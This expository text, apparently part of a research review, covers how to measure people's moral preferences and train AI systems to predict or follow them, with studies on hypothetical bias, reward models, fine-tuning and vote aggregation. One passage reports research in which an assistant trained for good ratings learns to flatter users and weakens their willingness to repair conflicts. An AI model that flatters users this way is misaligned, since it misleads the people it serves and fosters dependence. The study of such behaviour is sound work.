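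The stakes were also very low. Dickinson carried out a choice only for a randomly selected group, so most decisions affected no one, and the rest cost other people a dollar each. About 87% of participants saved the larger number in every scenario with bonuses on both tracks. Guessing that everyone would do this would therefore be right for about 87% of participants, without using any earlier answers.

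Evans and Brandt cite a meta-analysis of 82 studies with a similar result. In it, a hypothetical measure of how people share money predicted cooperation in both real and hypothetical games. So researchers can use hypothetical answers to compare how large groups will behave, but the link to behavior is too weak to predict what a particular person will do.

Personality traits that predict hypothetical choices don't reliably predict real ones either. In the mouse study, students with more psychopathic traits approved more of sacrifices in the hypothetical dilemmas but were no more likely to press the real button. In Dickinson's study, people with darker personalities were somewhat more likely to save the larger number of bonuses in every scenario with bonuses on both tracks. Theories about who makes utilitarian choices therefore need to be tested against real choices.

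### Ways to reduce hypothetical bias

Researchers have several remedies for hypothetical bias, but they can judge a remedy only by comparing the answers it produces with real choices. IDinsight tried several in its 2025 pilots, including a warning about the bias. No respondent faced a real version of the choice, so even a large change in the answers wouldn't have shown that they were more accurate. A warning can also overcorrect by making people say what they think a selfish person would do.

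Asking people what others would do is meant to remove the temptation to look good, but it depends on people being able to predict others' behavior. FeldmanHall and colleagues found reason to doubt this ability. They described their experiment to 88 people and asked how real shocks would affect participants' behavior. About three quarters expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real, but participants kept more. The survey asked only for the direction of the change, so people might do better at estimating an amount.

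The Cambridge experiments offer better support for making the hypothetical task more like the real one. Participants' answers were closer to real behavior when they decided round by round, with partial payments, than when they responded to written descriptions. This format needs only a computer, whereas having people meet the other person and feel a sample shock requires a laboratory. Replacing an all-or-nothing question with a range of amounts is therefore an easy first step whenever the real choice would allow a range.

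Extra detail can also introduce new influences. A player who has met the victim may respond to a friendly face, and one who watches an animation may start treating the task as entertainment. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* distinguishes experimental realism (people take the situation seriously) from mundane realism (the situation resembles everyday life). A designer who wants to predict ordinary behavior needs both, but the room with the electrodes had plenty of experimental realism and almost no mundane realism.

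Another remedy is to carry out a few randomly drawn choices, as in the Bonn experiments. Researchers can then ask about more situations than they could otherwise afford. But the chance of a choice being carried out must be large enough to matter. If a participant gives up £20 and the choice has a 1 in 300 chance of taking effect, the expected cost is less than 7p.

A researcher could also correct hypothetical answers with a formula. In the random-utility model, the mouse results correspond to adding about 1.0 to the score for pressing the button when the mice are real. The same correction would raise a 50% hypothetical approval rate to 73%. But the donation game would need a correction of about −0.2, which may just be chance, and the Cambridge experiment would need a large one in favor of keeping the money, so no single correction works for all moral choices. A correction estimated from one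 task may work for very similar tasks, but even then it would correct the average without showing which people will change their minds.

### What realism costs

To make a sacrifice real, a researcher has to put someone at risk or pretend to. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets chose mice because human victims would have to consent, and they thought a volunteer would spoil the dilemma. The later study used people who had consented. It didn't have to deceive participants about the shocks, but they may feel freer to hurt someone who has agreed to it than to hurt a worker on a railway track.

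Choices with real consequences can also make participants uncomfortable. Students in the mouse study rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and 59 of them gave the highest rating. One student left after seeing the cages.

Deception can also affect later research, since people who learn that the shocks were fake may doubt the next experimenter. Bostyn and Roets accept this risk but argue that some questions about harm can't be studied without deception, and that careful debriefing limits the damage. They also point out that people can disbelieve an experiment that contains no deception. Researchers who run such experiments often don't ask participants whether they believed what they were told.

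Charitable donations avoid both fake shocks and real injuries, and let researchers study real choices about human lives, which would otherwise be impossible. Bostyn and Roets object that when an experiment decides who gets an extra donation, everyone is at least as well off as they would have been without the experiment. Withholding a gift from someone far away may feel very different from hurting someone in the same room. The donation game therefore measures choices with real life-and-death consequences, but not willingness to cause harm.

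The biggest drawback of using real consequences is that researchers can ask far fewer questions. The mouse study needed 192 individual appointments to collect 192 choices about a single dilemma. On the Moral Machine, 15 visitors would produce that many in one session each. The shock experiments had 794 participants but varied only distance, gender and what had happened in the first round. Researchers could not use this method to estimate the weights people give to the Moral Machine's nine features, let alone the weights of a single person. And no ethics board would approve real choices about whether a child or an adult should die.

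Some research questions don't require observing real choices. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) note that few people ever have to decide whom to kill or save. Most people will only judge those who do, or vote on the rules those decision-makers must follow. To learn which rule people would support for self-driving cars, it makes more sense to ask them about the rule than to observe what they do when given a button and 20 seconds to decide.

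A real choice is not always a better measure of a moral preference. Someone who says that hurting a stranger for £20 is wrong, and then does it, may have meant what they said but been tempted by the money. The first section defines a moral preference as separate from self-interest, so the hypothetical answer could better reflect what they value, even if the real choice better predicts what they will do. But they could also have given that answer to look good. Asking them afterwards whether they stand by the choice would help distinguish these explanations, especially if they can answer in private.

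For most projects, it is practical to ask many hypothetical questions and test a few of them with real consequences. The real tests should cover the conflict that matters most and use the same options and wording as the hypothetical version. Randomly assigning people to one version or the other would show whether the average choice differs between them. Having a separate group do both, several weeks apart, would show whether each person's hypothetical answer matches their real choice. Half of that group should face the real choice first, because saying what is right can change what a person does next.

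## Training an AI system to predict a person's moral choices

A few dozen answers from a game cover very few of the situations in which a program might have to act for someone, so the program has to predict the person's other choices from those answers. Developers can train a model to score options, fine-tune a language model on the person's choices, or describe the person in the language model's prompt.

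### Getting choices into a model

A reward model gives each option a score, which it learns from pairs of options labelled with the one the person picked. Suppose Ana gives a kidney to patient A rather than patient B, but the model currently scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. Under the random-utility formula, that gap gives her choice a probability of 38%. The training program measures the error as −ln(0.38), or about 0.97, and adjusts the model to reduce it. If A's score ends up 1 higher than B's, the probability rises to 73% and the error falls to 0.31. The program does this across all of Ana's pairs to make the total error as small as possible. Developers can then use the scores to pick the best of several actions, or as the reward when they train another model by trial and error.

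In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features. A few dozen choices can show roughly which of five or six features someone cares about most, but not exactly how much. Other reward models are neural networks that take a written description as input, so the researcher doesn't have to list the features. These networks have so many adjustable numbers that they could fit all of Ana's choices perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones. It makes more sense to train the network on many people's choices first and then adjust a small part of it for each user, an approach similar to partial pooling.

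Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on new examples. Each example describes a situation and gives the answer the model should produce, and training adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. A few dozen examples might teach it a broad tendency, such as favoring the young, along with any accidental patterns in the examples.

A developer can put a written profile, made up of the person's past choices or a summary of them, into the prompt without changing the model. This method needs the least data because a language model has already learned a lot about which attitudes tend to go together. If the profile mentions that someone was once scammed, the model can predict that they will distrust a strange email. Such predictions may be stereotypes, but the user can at least read the profile and correct it.

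### Predicting answers from a written profile

*An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025) tested written profiles with a game about digital privacy. Ten people aged 21 to 66 played in two groups of five, with a researcher as game master. The players created characters and worked through eight scenarios, then a final one about a data breach. In the first scenario, a message that seemed to come from a ministry invited them to enter a prize draw. They could ignore it, give a secondary email address or hand over all their details.

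Players kept diaries of their decisions, feelings and disagreements. Afterwards, they discussed how the game compared with their own lives. The researchers put all this and their own notes into a table for each player, which they gave to the AI model GPT-4o. They also gave the model documents about anthropology and told it to write a profile of each player as an anthropologist would.

A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer outside a bar to get a discount. GPT-4o predicted their answers under four conditions.

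| What GPT-4o knew about the player | With anthropological guidance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 80% correct | 70% correct |
| Game choices only, reduced to yes or no | 63% correct | 41% correct |

The anthropological guidance improved the predictions from the full tables for seven players and made no difference for the other three. This is encouraging, but each percentage is based on only 100 predictions. The researchers also compared GPT-4o only with other versions of itself. If most players gave the same answer to most questions, guessing the most common answer every time might have done as well. The 41% is worse than tossing a coin, so that version's predictions may have been based on a wrong estimate of how cautious the group was.

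The full tables also contained much information from outside the game, including players' accounts of their real habits. One player mentioned regularly using the university's public Wi-Fi without worrying about it. Anyone who knows this can predict an answer about public Wi-Fi without knowing what the player did in the game. To find out what the game adds, the researchers could give the model only the accounts of real habits and see whether its accuracy falls.

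Many of the questions were also more about prudence than morality. For example, scanning an unknown QR code mainly puts the person's own data at risk. De Ninno and colleagues use the broader idea of "soft ethics", the preferences that guide people's behavior within the law.

The diaries and discussions recorded reasons that the choices alone would not have shown. One player found evidence of a scam but decided not to go to the police, explaining that the authorities had ignored a similar report in the past. Without that explanation, the decision could look like indifference. A model given this reason might correctly predict that the player would still warn a friend.

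### Teaching a model by example

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested fine-tuning under ideal conditions, using examples with no human inconsistency. They invented two characters and calculated what each would do in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, a player can usually earn more by defecting, but both players earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. One player moved first, and the other saw that move before responding.

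One character was selfish and maximized its own expected payoff. The other was "Kantian" and maximized

(1 − κ) × (its expected payoff) + κ × (its payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

with κ set to 0.5. The part after the plus sign represents Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 400 examples for each character. Each example included the payoffs, the reasoning and the best strategy. In one, the selfish character expected 28% of players to cooperate if it cooperated first and 11% to cooperate if it defected first. Its expected score was therefore 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points for cooperating first and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 points for defecting first, so it cooperated.

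Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for human players, and it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. It still cooperated a great deal whether a short profile in the prompt described it as selfish or moral. After fine-tuning, the selfish version never returned cooperation, while the Kantian version returned it 89% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore worked much better than a short profile, although a profile with examples might have done better than a short one. Two other models, o3-mini and o4-mini, played selfishly without special training, so the same profile could produce different behavior in models with different tendencies.

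Because Lu and colleagues knew the preferences behind the examples, they could check how well the models had learned them. Their estimate of κ from the Kantian version's choices was 0.41, fairly close to the correct value of 0.5. For the selfish version, the correct value was zero, but the estimate rose from 0.05 before training to 0.17 afterwards.

The selfish version also cooperated first in every game, even when this was clearly a mistake. In one game, its own stated expectations implied that cooperating would earn 27.5 points and defecting about 50. The researchers suspect that their choice of examples caused this. They had included many games in which cooperating first was the selfish character's best move, to distinguish it from other characters, and the model seems to have learned to cooperate first without learning the reason for it. Training a model mostly on especially revealing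 dilemmas could cause the same problem.

#### From games to self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on questions about self-driving cars from an earlier survey of people. All the versions of GPT-4o answered every time that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. About three quarters of people agreed. The version without fine-tuning gave the same answer as the others, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning.

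The versions differed more when participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy each type of car. The researchers asked them to imagine riding in it with a family member or a coworker.

| Car and companion | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
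| Protects passengers, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

People preferred the car that would protect them, even though they tended to think that saving more lives was right. None of the models reproduced this preference. Training on the prisoner's dilemma did not make the selfish version selfish in general. Lu and colleagues consider its answers consistent with self-interest because it became less willing to buy the life-saving car when a family member was on board. But a selfish buyer should want the car that protects passengers, and this version showed almost no willingness to buy it. The spread of its answers implies that it would have bought neither car in four out of five runs with a family member.

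It would be hard to get 400 examples from one person. At 60 pairs per session, as in the kidney studies, it would take seven sessions, and some of the person's answers would contradict each other.

### Choosing the next question

In active learning, a program chooses each question based on the previous answers, which can make better use of a short session. Suppose Ana's answers strongly suggest that she favors patients who would gain more years of life, but leave unclear whether she cares more about waiting time or dependents. The program can then show her two patients who differ only in those two features.

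*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two such methods with asking random questions. One picks the pair whose options the current model scores most nearly equal. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many plausible sets of weights and picks a pair whose answer should best narrow them down. The researchers tested the methods on simulated people, whose true preferences they knew. Each simulated person answered 5 to 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features, and the researchers then checked the model's predictions on 1,000 new pairs.

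Both methods did better than asking random questions when preferences were stable and followed a weighted sum. The Bayesian method also worked well when people were inconsistent only on close decisions, and it was ahead after as few as 20 questions. But when the weights varied randomly from one question to the next, neither method had an advantage in most tests.

When a person's preferences changed lastingly during a session, active learning could do worse than asking random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered, and even after a complete change of preferences it overtook random questions within about 20 more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active learning methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They kept choosing questions based partly on answers that no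 longer applied.

Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the model had the wrong form, for instance because the simulated person used if-then rules or considered a factor missing from the model. The program then chooses the question that would be most informative under incorrect assumptions about how the person decides.

Real people probably have several of these problems at once. In the kidney studies, participants were less consistent on close decisions, and their weights also seemed to shift between sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to older answers or using a more flexible model, but the designer needs to know which problem to expect. Including some randomly chosen questions would be an easy precaution. It would also test the model more fairly, because a program that selects near-ties collects unusually difficult questions.

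### Reasoning that simple weights miss

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they would decide who should receive a kidney. Participants said which patient features mattered, chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. Some cared about waiting time only if it exceeded about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One participant considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others said that dependents mattered only if they were young. Several ignored small differences, and some based difficult decisions on a single feature.

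A weighted sum can badly mispredict people who care whether a patient has dependents but not how many. Suppose someone chooses a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 88% of the time, but has no preference between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two. If the training data contain equal numbers of both comparisons, the person chooses the patient with more dependents 69% of the time overall, and the model gives each dependent a weight of ln(69/31), or 0.8. The model then predicts that this person will choose a patient with four dependents over a patient with one 92% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

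A researcher who knows about the rule can easily fix this by having the model use "has any dependents" instead of the number of dependents. The same fix won't work for everyone, because the interviews show that people follow different rules. A model flexible enough to discover each person's rules from choices alone would need far more choices.

Four of the 20 participants also changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, but later used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure about some of their judgments, and several wanted more information. If someone makes different assumptions about the missing information on different days, their answers will vary even if their values stay the same.

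These explanations help show what to include in a model, but people can make up reasons after deciding. When the researchers showed participants five decision strategies, many said that weighing the features best described what they did, but they could say only which weights were larger and couldn't give their values. A stronger test would be to collect many choices from each person, fit both a weighted sum and a model with that person's stated rules, and check which better predicts new choices.

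Keswani and colleagues argue that people will find it hard to trust a system that makes the same decisions they would, but in a different way. One participant worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process". Accurate predictions may be enough for routine cases, but in unfamiliar cases, such as the patient with four dependents, a model with the wrong rule can fail even if it has always been right before.

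### Learning from other people's choices first

Since one person provides so little data, a model can start from what people in general tend to choose. *Would you Rather?* (Tay, Ong and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to predict these general preferences. It used 194,525 questions, each with at least 500 votes, from a website where players choose between two options. The best of the three language models tested predicted the more popular option 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

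The models are now badly out of date, but the collection still shows the limits of this kind of data. Many of the questions were about taste, such as whether people would rather have a Mac or a PC. Players generally voted to see how well they matched the majority, which may have encouraged some to guess what others would say. And because the researchers used vote totals, they couldn't tell whether people who chose one option on one question tended to choose a particular option on another.

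*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used more clearly moral material. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with 51,776 judgments from other users. In one conflict, a parent of two asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the posts, partly so that the models they tested couldn't repeat what they had memorized from the forum.

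Researchers asked each model about a dilemma once for each human judgment, then compared the shares of model and human answers that called the behavior acceptable. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' shares differed from the human ones by about 34 percentage points on average. If people split evenly, a model with a gap that size gives the same verdict about 84% of the time. Combining the answers of several models reduced the gap to about 30 points. Prompts that told a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender did no better than the best plain prompts.

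The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Russo and colleagues then gave the models profiles of the values that people tend to mention on each topic, which improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%.

Even a model that perfectly matched the overall distribution of answers would not be good enough to act for one user. If people split evenly on whether the parent should pay, the model could reproduce that split and still have only a 50% chance of predicting Ana's answer. Her own answers are most useful on divisive questions like this, while general data help most where she probably agrees with everyone else.

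Larger models don't remove this need. Takemoto found that larger models came closer to the Moral Machine's average human weights, but at the rate he measured, halving the distance would take about 1,000 times as many parameters. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models. Size explained about half of the variation in distance, and most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, so the trend may not hold for current ones. The study also compared models with average human weights, not with one person's.

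### How faults in a game become faults in the system

A common way to test a model is to withhold some of a person's answers from training and see whether the model predicts them. This catches a model that has only memorized its training examples, but it can miss faults that the training and test questions share.

#### Unstable answers

If Ana changes her usual answer on one in seven hard questions, the training program will treat those answers as correct too. Boerstler and colleagues warn that a tool built on such answers may make decisions that don't fit the person's values.

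If Ana answers the same question three times and chooses patient A twice and patient B once, the developer can train the model to give A a probability of two thirds instead of certainty. How often she changes her answer also shows the highest accuracy the model could reach. When the model's prediction is close to 50%, the program should ask her instead of deciding.

The model should also be more accurate than a simple guess based on other people's choices. In the kidney studies, models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs. A personal model with 75% accuracy would therefore have learned very little about the person.

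#### Missing options

A reward model trained on Bigman and Gray's forced choices would give a large weight to being a woman, even though nearly everyone chose to treat men and women equally when they had that option. More forced choices between men and women would not reveal the mistake, because the model would predict them well.

The test questions therefore need options that the training questions lacked, such as equal treatment, a compromise or a refusal to choose. They should also include cases that leave out an important fact, to see whether the program asks for it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models and found only three that tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

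#### Familiar situations

A model may predict new kidney choices well and still fail when the story changes. The selfish version of GPT-4o was no longer convincing when Lu and colleagues asked it about cars. Developers can test for this by leaving whole types of situation out of the training data, starting with values outside the training range, then a new story with the same moral conflict, and then a different conflict. The weak links between the six games in Bonn suggest that models will often fail the last test. A model that fails it should predict only the type of decision it was trained on.

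Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers they examined used fixed sets of cases, and nearly all pointed out the morally relevant facts in advance. A program acting for someone would have to notice those facts itself, perhaps in a long email that never mentions ethics.

#### Invented stakes

In the mouse experiment, students were more willing to press the button when the cages were real, so a model trained on the imaginary choices would underestimate how many people would press it. The model could still pass any number of tests based on hypothetical choices, because those choices would contain the same bias.

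Researchers can detect this error only by observing real decisions, which are hard to arrange for dilemmas about kidneys and runaway trolleys but fairly easy for digital privacy. De Ninno and colleagues asked players whether they would scan the QR code outside a bar. If the players consented to being observed later, a researcher could put a harmless code on a real flyer, record who scans it and compare the results with the model's predictions. Some players who had said no would probably scan it anyway. The researcher would then need to ask them whether a program should follow what they said or what they did.

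## Deciding which preferences an AI system should follow

When people say one thing and do another, a program acting for them can't match both. Researchers use the term alignment target for the preferences or values that developers train an AI system to follow. For a program with a single user, the target could be what the user does, chooses in hypothetical cases, or would endorse after reflection.

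Suppose a program manages Ben's money, and a large retailer mistakenly refunds him £60 twice. When this happened last year, he kept the extra £60. In a choice game, he says that customers should always return such money. After discussing it with a friend for an hour, he decides that a customer should tell the retailer once and give the money to charity if nobody replies. A program trained on Ben's behavior would keep the money, while one trained on his game answers would keep trying to return it. A program that followed his considered view would email the retailer once and donate the money if it got no reply.

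### The case for and against each target

Honesty would have cost Ben £60, so his behavior shows how he weighs honesty against money he would actually lose. Behavior can also reveal values that people can't put into words. But it also reflects weakness and pressure. Ben may have been behind on his rent that month, or may have meant to email the retailer and forgotten. The program is never short of rent money, so if it copied Ben, it would repeat his lapse without the pressure that may have excused it.

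Training an assistant on what users like has a similar problem, because an assistant trained to earn good ratings and return visits would learn to flatter. In an experiment on hypothetical conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received flattering responses from an AI rated them 0.6 points higher than other people rated theirs, and were 0.8 points more inclined to use the AI again. They were also 1.3 points less willing to repair the conflict.

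Game answers can cover thousands of situations that Ben has never faced, and he gives them without the temptation of real money. The main objection is that Ben loses nothing by saying he would return the money, and hypothetical choices can differ greatly from real ones. A partial remedy is to tell him beforehand that the program will act on his answers, which makes them instructions that could cost him £60.

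Reflection gives Ben a chance to correct his own mistakes. The most ambitious version of this idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would follow "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that this treats people as black boxes whose wishes the AI has to guess. Nobody can observe what Ben would think after unlimited reflection. We can observe what he thinks after an hour with a friend, but a different friend might have led him to a different view. A company could also claim that its program can predict what Ben would want on reflection, and he couldn't check.

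The preferences Ben would endorse on reflection still seem the best target, because no other target lets him reject something he did or said. His behavior and game answers are then evidence of what he would endorse. When they conflict, the program can show him both and ask which he stands by.

Some language models already seem closer to people's stated ideals than to how people behave. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether a witness should report a crime. The models nearly always answered that reporting was right, even when the criminal was a friend or relative. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the criminal was someone close. When asked what they would do, the models gave answers closer to what they had called right than to what they had predicted people would do.

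The paper treats this as a lack of sensitivity to relationships. Whether it is a fault depends on why people stay silent. Someone who protects a brother may be acting out of a loyalty they would endorse after reflection, or may just dread a family row. A record of who reported whom doesn't show which motive they had.

### What people want from a machine

People may want a machine to follow a different standard from their own, in which case "What would you do?" is the wrong question to ask players. They may also want one standard for machines in general and another for the machine they own.

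*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found the second kind of difference in six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 259 people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a car that might sacrifice them and a family member in this way. The median rating was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

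Another survey asked people to divide 100 points among several driving programs. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and 33 as a program to buy.

These answers can be consistent, since someone can sincerely believe that all cars should minimize deaths and still not want to be the only person taking the risk. A law that applied to everyone would solve that problem, but participants tended to oppose one. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. They also thought opinions might change, since the public debate had barely begun in 2015.

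All of these answers are hypothetical, including the ones about buying. Few people would buy the car that most consider more moral, so a developer could build a different car depending on whether the hypothetical question is about morality or about buying.

Studies have found mixed evidence on whether people judge machines and humans differently in moral dilemmas. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes research by Malle and colleagues in which people judged it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Komatsu and colleagues found no such difference. People may also object to a machine making the decision at all. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave driving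 dilemmas to a human driver.

People seem more comfortable with an AI that checks whether others follow moral rules than with one that makes moral decisions itself. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people rated their preference for AI in one of these two roles. The average was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making moral decisions. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily. People who considered the checking role more often mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives (35%, compared with 18%). Those who considered the decision-making role more often mentioned that every moral situation is unique (52%, compared with 33%).

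Ben might likewise want his program to remind him about the refund and leave the email to him. In a game, researchers could find this out by asking what the program should do and including "ask me first" among the options.

### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get closer to people's considered views with a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. They designed it for a model that many people share, rather than for one user. It has three steps:

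1. **Interview.** The participant picks a difficult message that someone might send to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A program based on GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider when replying. If the participant gives a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the program asks about choices they have made in their own life and what they paid attention to. It summarizes the answers on a "values card", which the participant can edit.
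2. **Comparison.** The participant reads short stories, also by GPT-4, about people who move from one value to another, and says whether each person became wiser. The researchers count a value as wiser if someone who adopts it no longer needs the old one, because it clarifies what mattered about the old value or balances it against something else.
3. **Graph.** If most participants agree that a value is wiser in a particular context, the researchers draw an arrow to it from the other value. They then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages. A value earns more credit for beating one that has itself beaten others.

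The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair, whether or not it had won.

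The ranking also seemed to reflect relevant experience. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was one the researchers called "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

It is encouraging that people could agree on this much about abortion. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving a persuasive story. Researchers could test this by giving half of them a story in which someone moves in the opposite direction. People who feel represented may also still dislike how a model behaves, and the researchers had not yet trained one on the graph. The researchers also acknowledge that they asked participants which values the participants themselves would use in replying, and that the best values for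 a chatbot may be different.

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging because it ignores context and discards what people have learned over time. Their own method still depends on majorities, but participants vote on which values are wiser rather than on what the chatbot should say.

### Whether people would accept the results of reflection

People who disagree about abortion may still agree on how to settle the disagreement. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 American online workers to judge seven ways of arriving at good social policy, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking for a long time. They also asked them to imagine a future society where everyone was well-meaning and far smarter than the smartest people today. Participants on average agreed with every method except relying on friends and family, even if the process in that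 society led to the opposite of their own view on abortion.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence, partly because people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Most participants also expected each process to move towards their own views, which makes the processes easy to accept. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a given moral belief in the next ten years. So people may support reflection in principle while expecting it to change only other people's minds.

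The survey didn't mention AI, but a later one in the same series did. Letting the company choose an AI's instructions was unpopular. Following the user's values was popular for a personal assistant but less popular for an AI that advises the government. Telling the AI to consider many outcomes and choose the best one for society was popular in every setting.

Both surveys measured hypothetical agreement. In a harder test, researchers would give a group real money and have its members agree in advance to let a panel choose a charity after a long debate. They would then count how many members try to withdraw when the panel chooses a charity they dislike.

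### Combining many people's choices

A car or a public chatbot can't follow each person's values separately. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that combines the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. It estimates value weights for each visitor, averages them into one set, and uses that set to score the options in a new dilemma. They intended it for cases where a car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no law covers the choice.

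Averaging is a shortcut, because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million separate models. The averaged weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changes the winner, but the models may still represent the visitors poorly, because each visitor made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 voters, the method identified the correct winner only 84% of the time even when each voter made 30 choices.

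More questions and better-informed voters can help. Some of the same researchers worked on a similar system for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen staff, volunteers, donors and recipients took part, and many answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted participants' choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

#### How averaging can override a firm rule

Suppose ten people play a game about whether a car should swerve into a bystander to save a larger group. All ten give a weight of 1 to each additional life saved, after subtracting the bystander's. Seven of them mildly dislike swerving, which takes 0.5 off the score. The other three believe that a car must never swerve into a bystander. The game never offers more than four additional lives, so suppose the model gives these three a penalty of 4. The average penalty is

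0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.55

The car will therefore swerve whenever doing so saves at least two additional lives. A simple majority vote would have been worse for the three, since the other seven would swerve to save even one. But the three believe that hitting a bystander is wrong even when the benefit is large, and averaging treats their rule as an objection that saving enough lives can outweigh.

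That penalty is also arbitrary. If it were 100 for each of the three, the average would be 30.35, and the car would let 30 additional people die before it swerved. Refusals cause the same problem in a survey average.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, prove a more general result about averaging. They imagine two groups, each with its own set of weights, and measure disagreement as the angle between the two sets. As the disagreement grows, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputes. Their formulas imply that a minority of 30% would win about 26% of disputes at 90 degrees, where the groups disagree on half of all cases, and about 13% at 150 degrees.

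The minority can do even worse if people exaggerate their answers to influence the average. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate enough to get exactly what it wants. If the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute.

Other methods have different faults. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in this two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person gives the minority its proportional share and also rewards honesty, but few people would want to decide by lottery whom a car hits.

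#### Giving a minority a veto

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, rather than which one is best. People rank the options and say which they find acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, it burdens a minority too heavily, or a clearly better option exists, such as one everybody accepts.

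The researchers' preferred veto rule covers the first two reasons. A group whose members all find an option unacceptable can block it if

(size of the group) / (number of people who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that everyone in the group prefers to it)

Suppose the same ten people consider four policies on swerving into a bystander. The three with the firm rule accept only "never" and like each later policy in the table less than the one before. The other seven accept the other three policies and like "never" least.

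| When the car may swerve | People who accept it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | Blocked by the seven |
| To save at least five additional lives | 7 | Allowed |
| To save at least two additional lives | 7 | Allowed |
| To save any additional lives | 7 | Blocked by the three |

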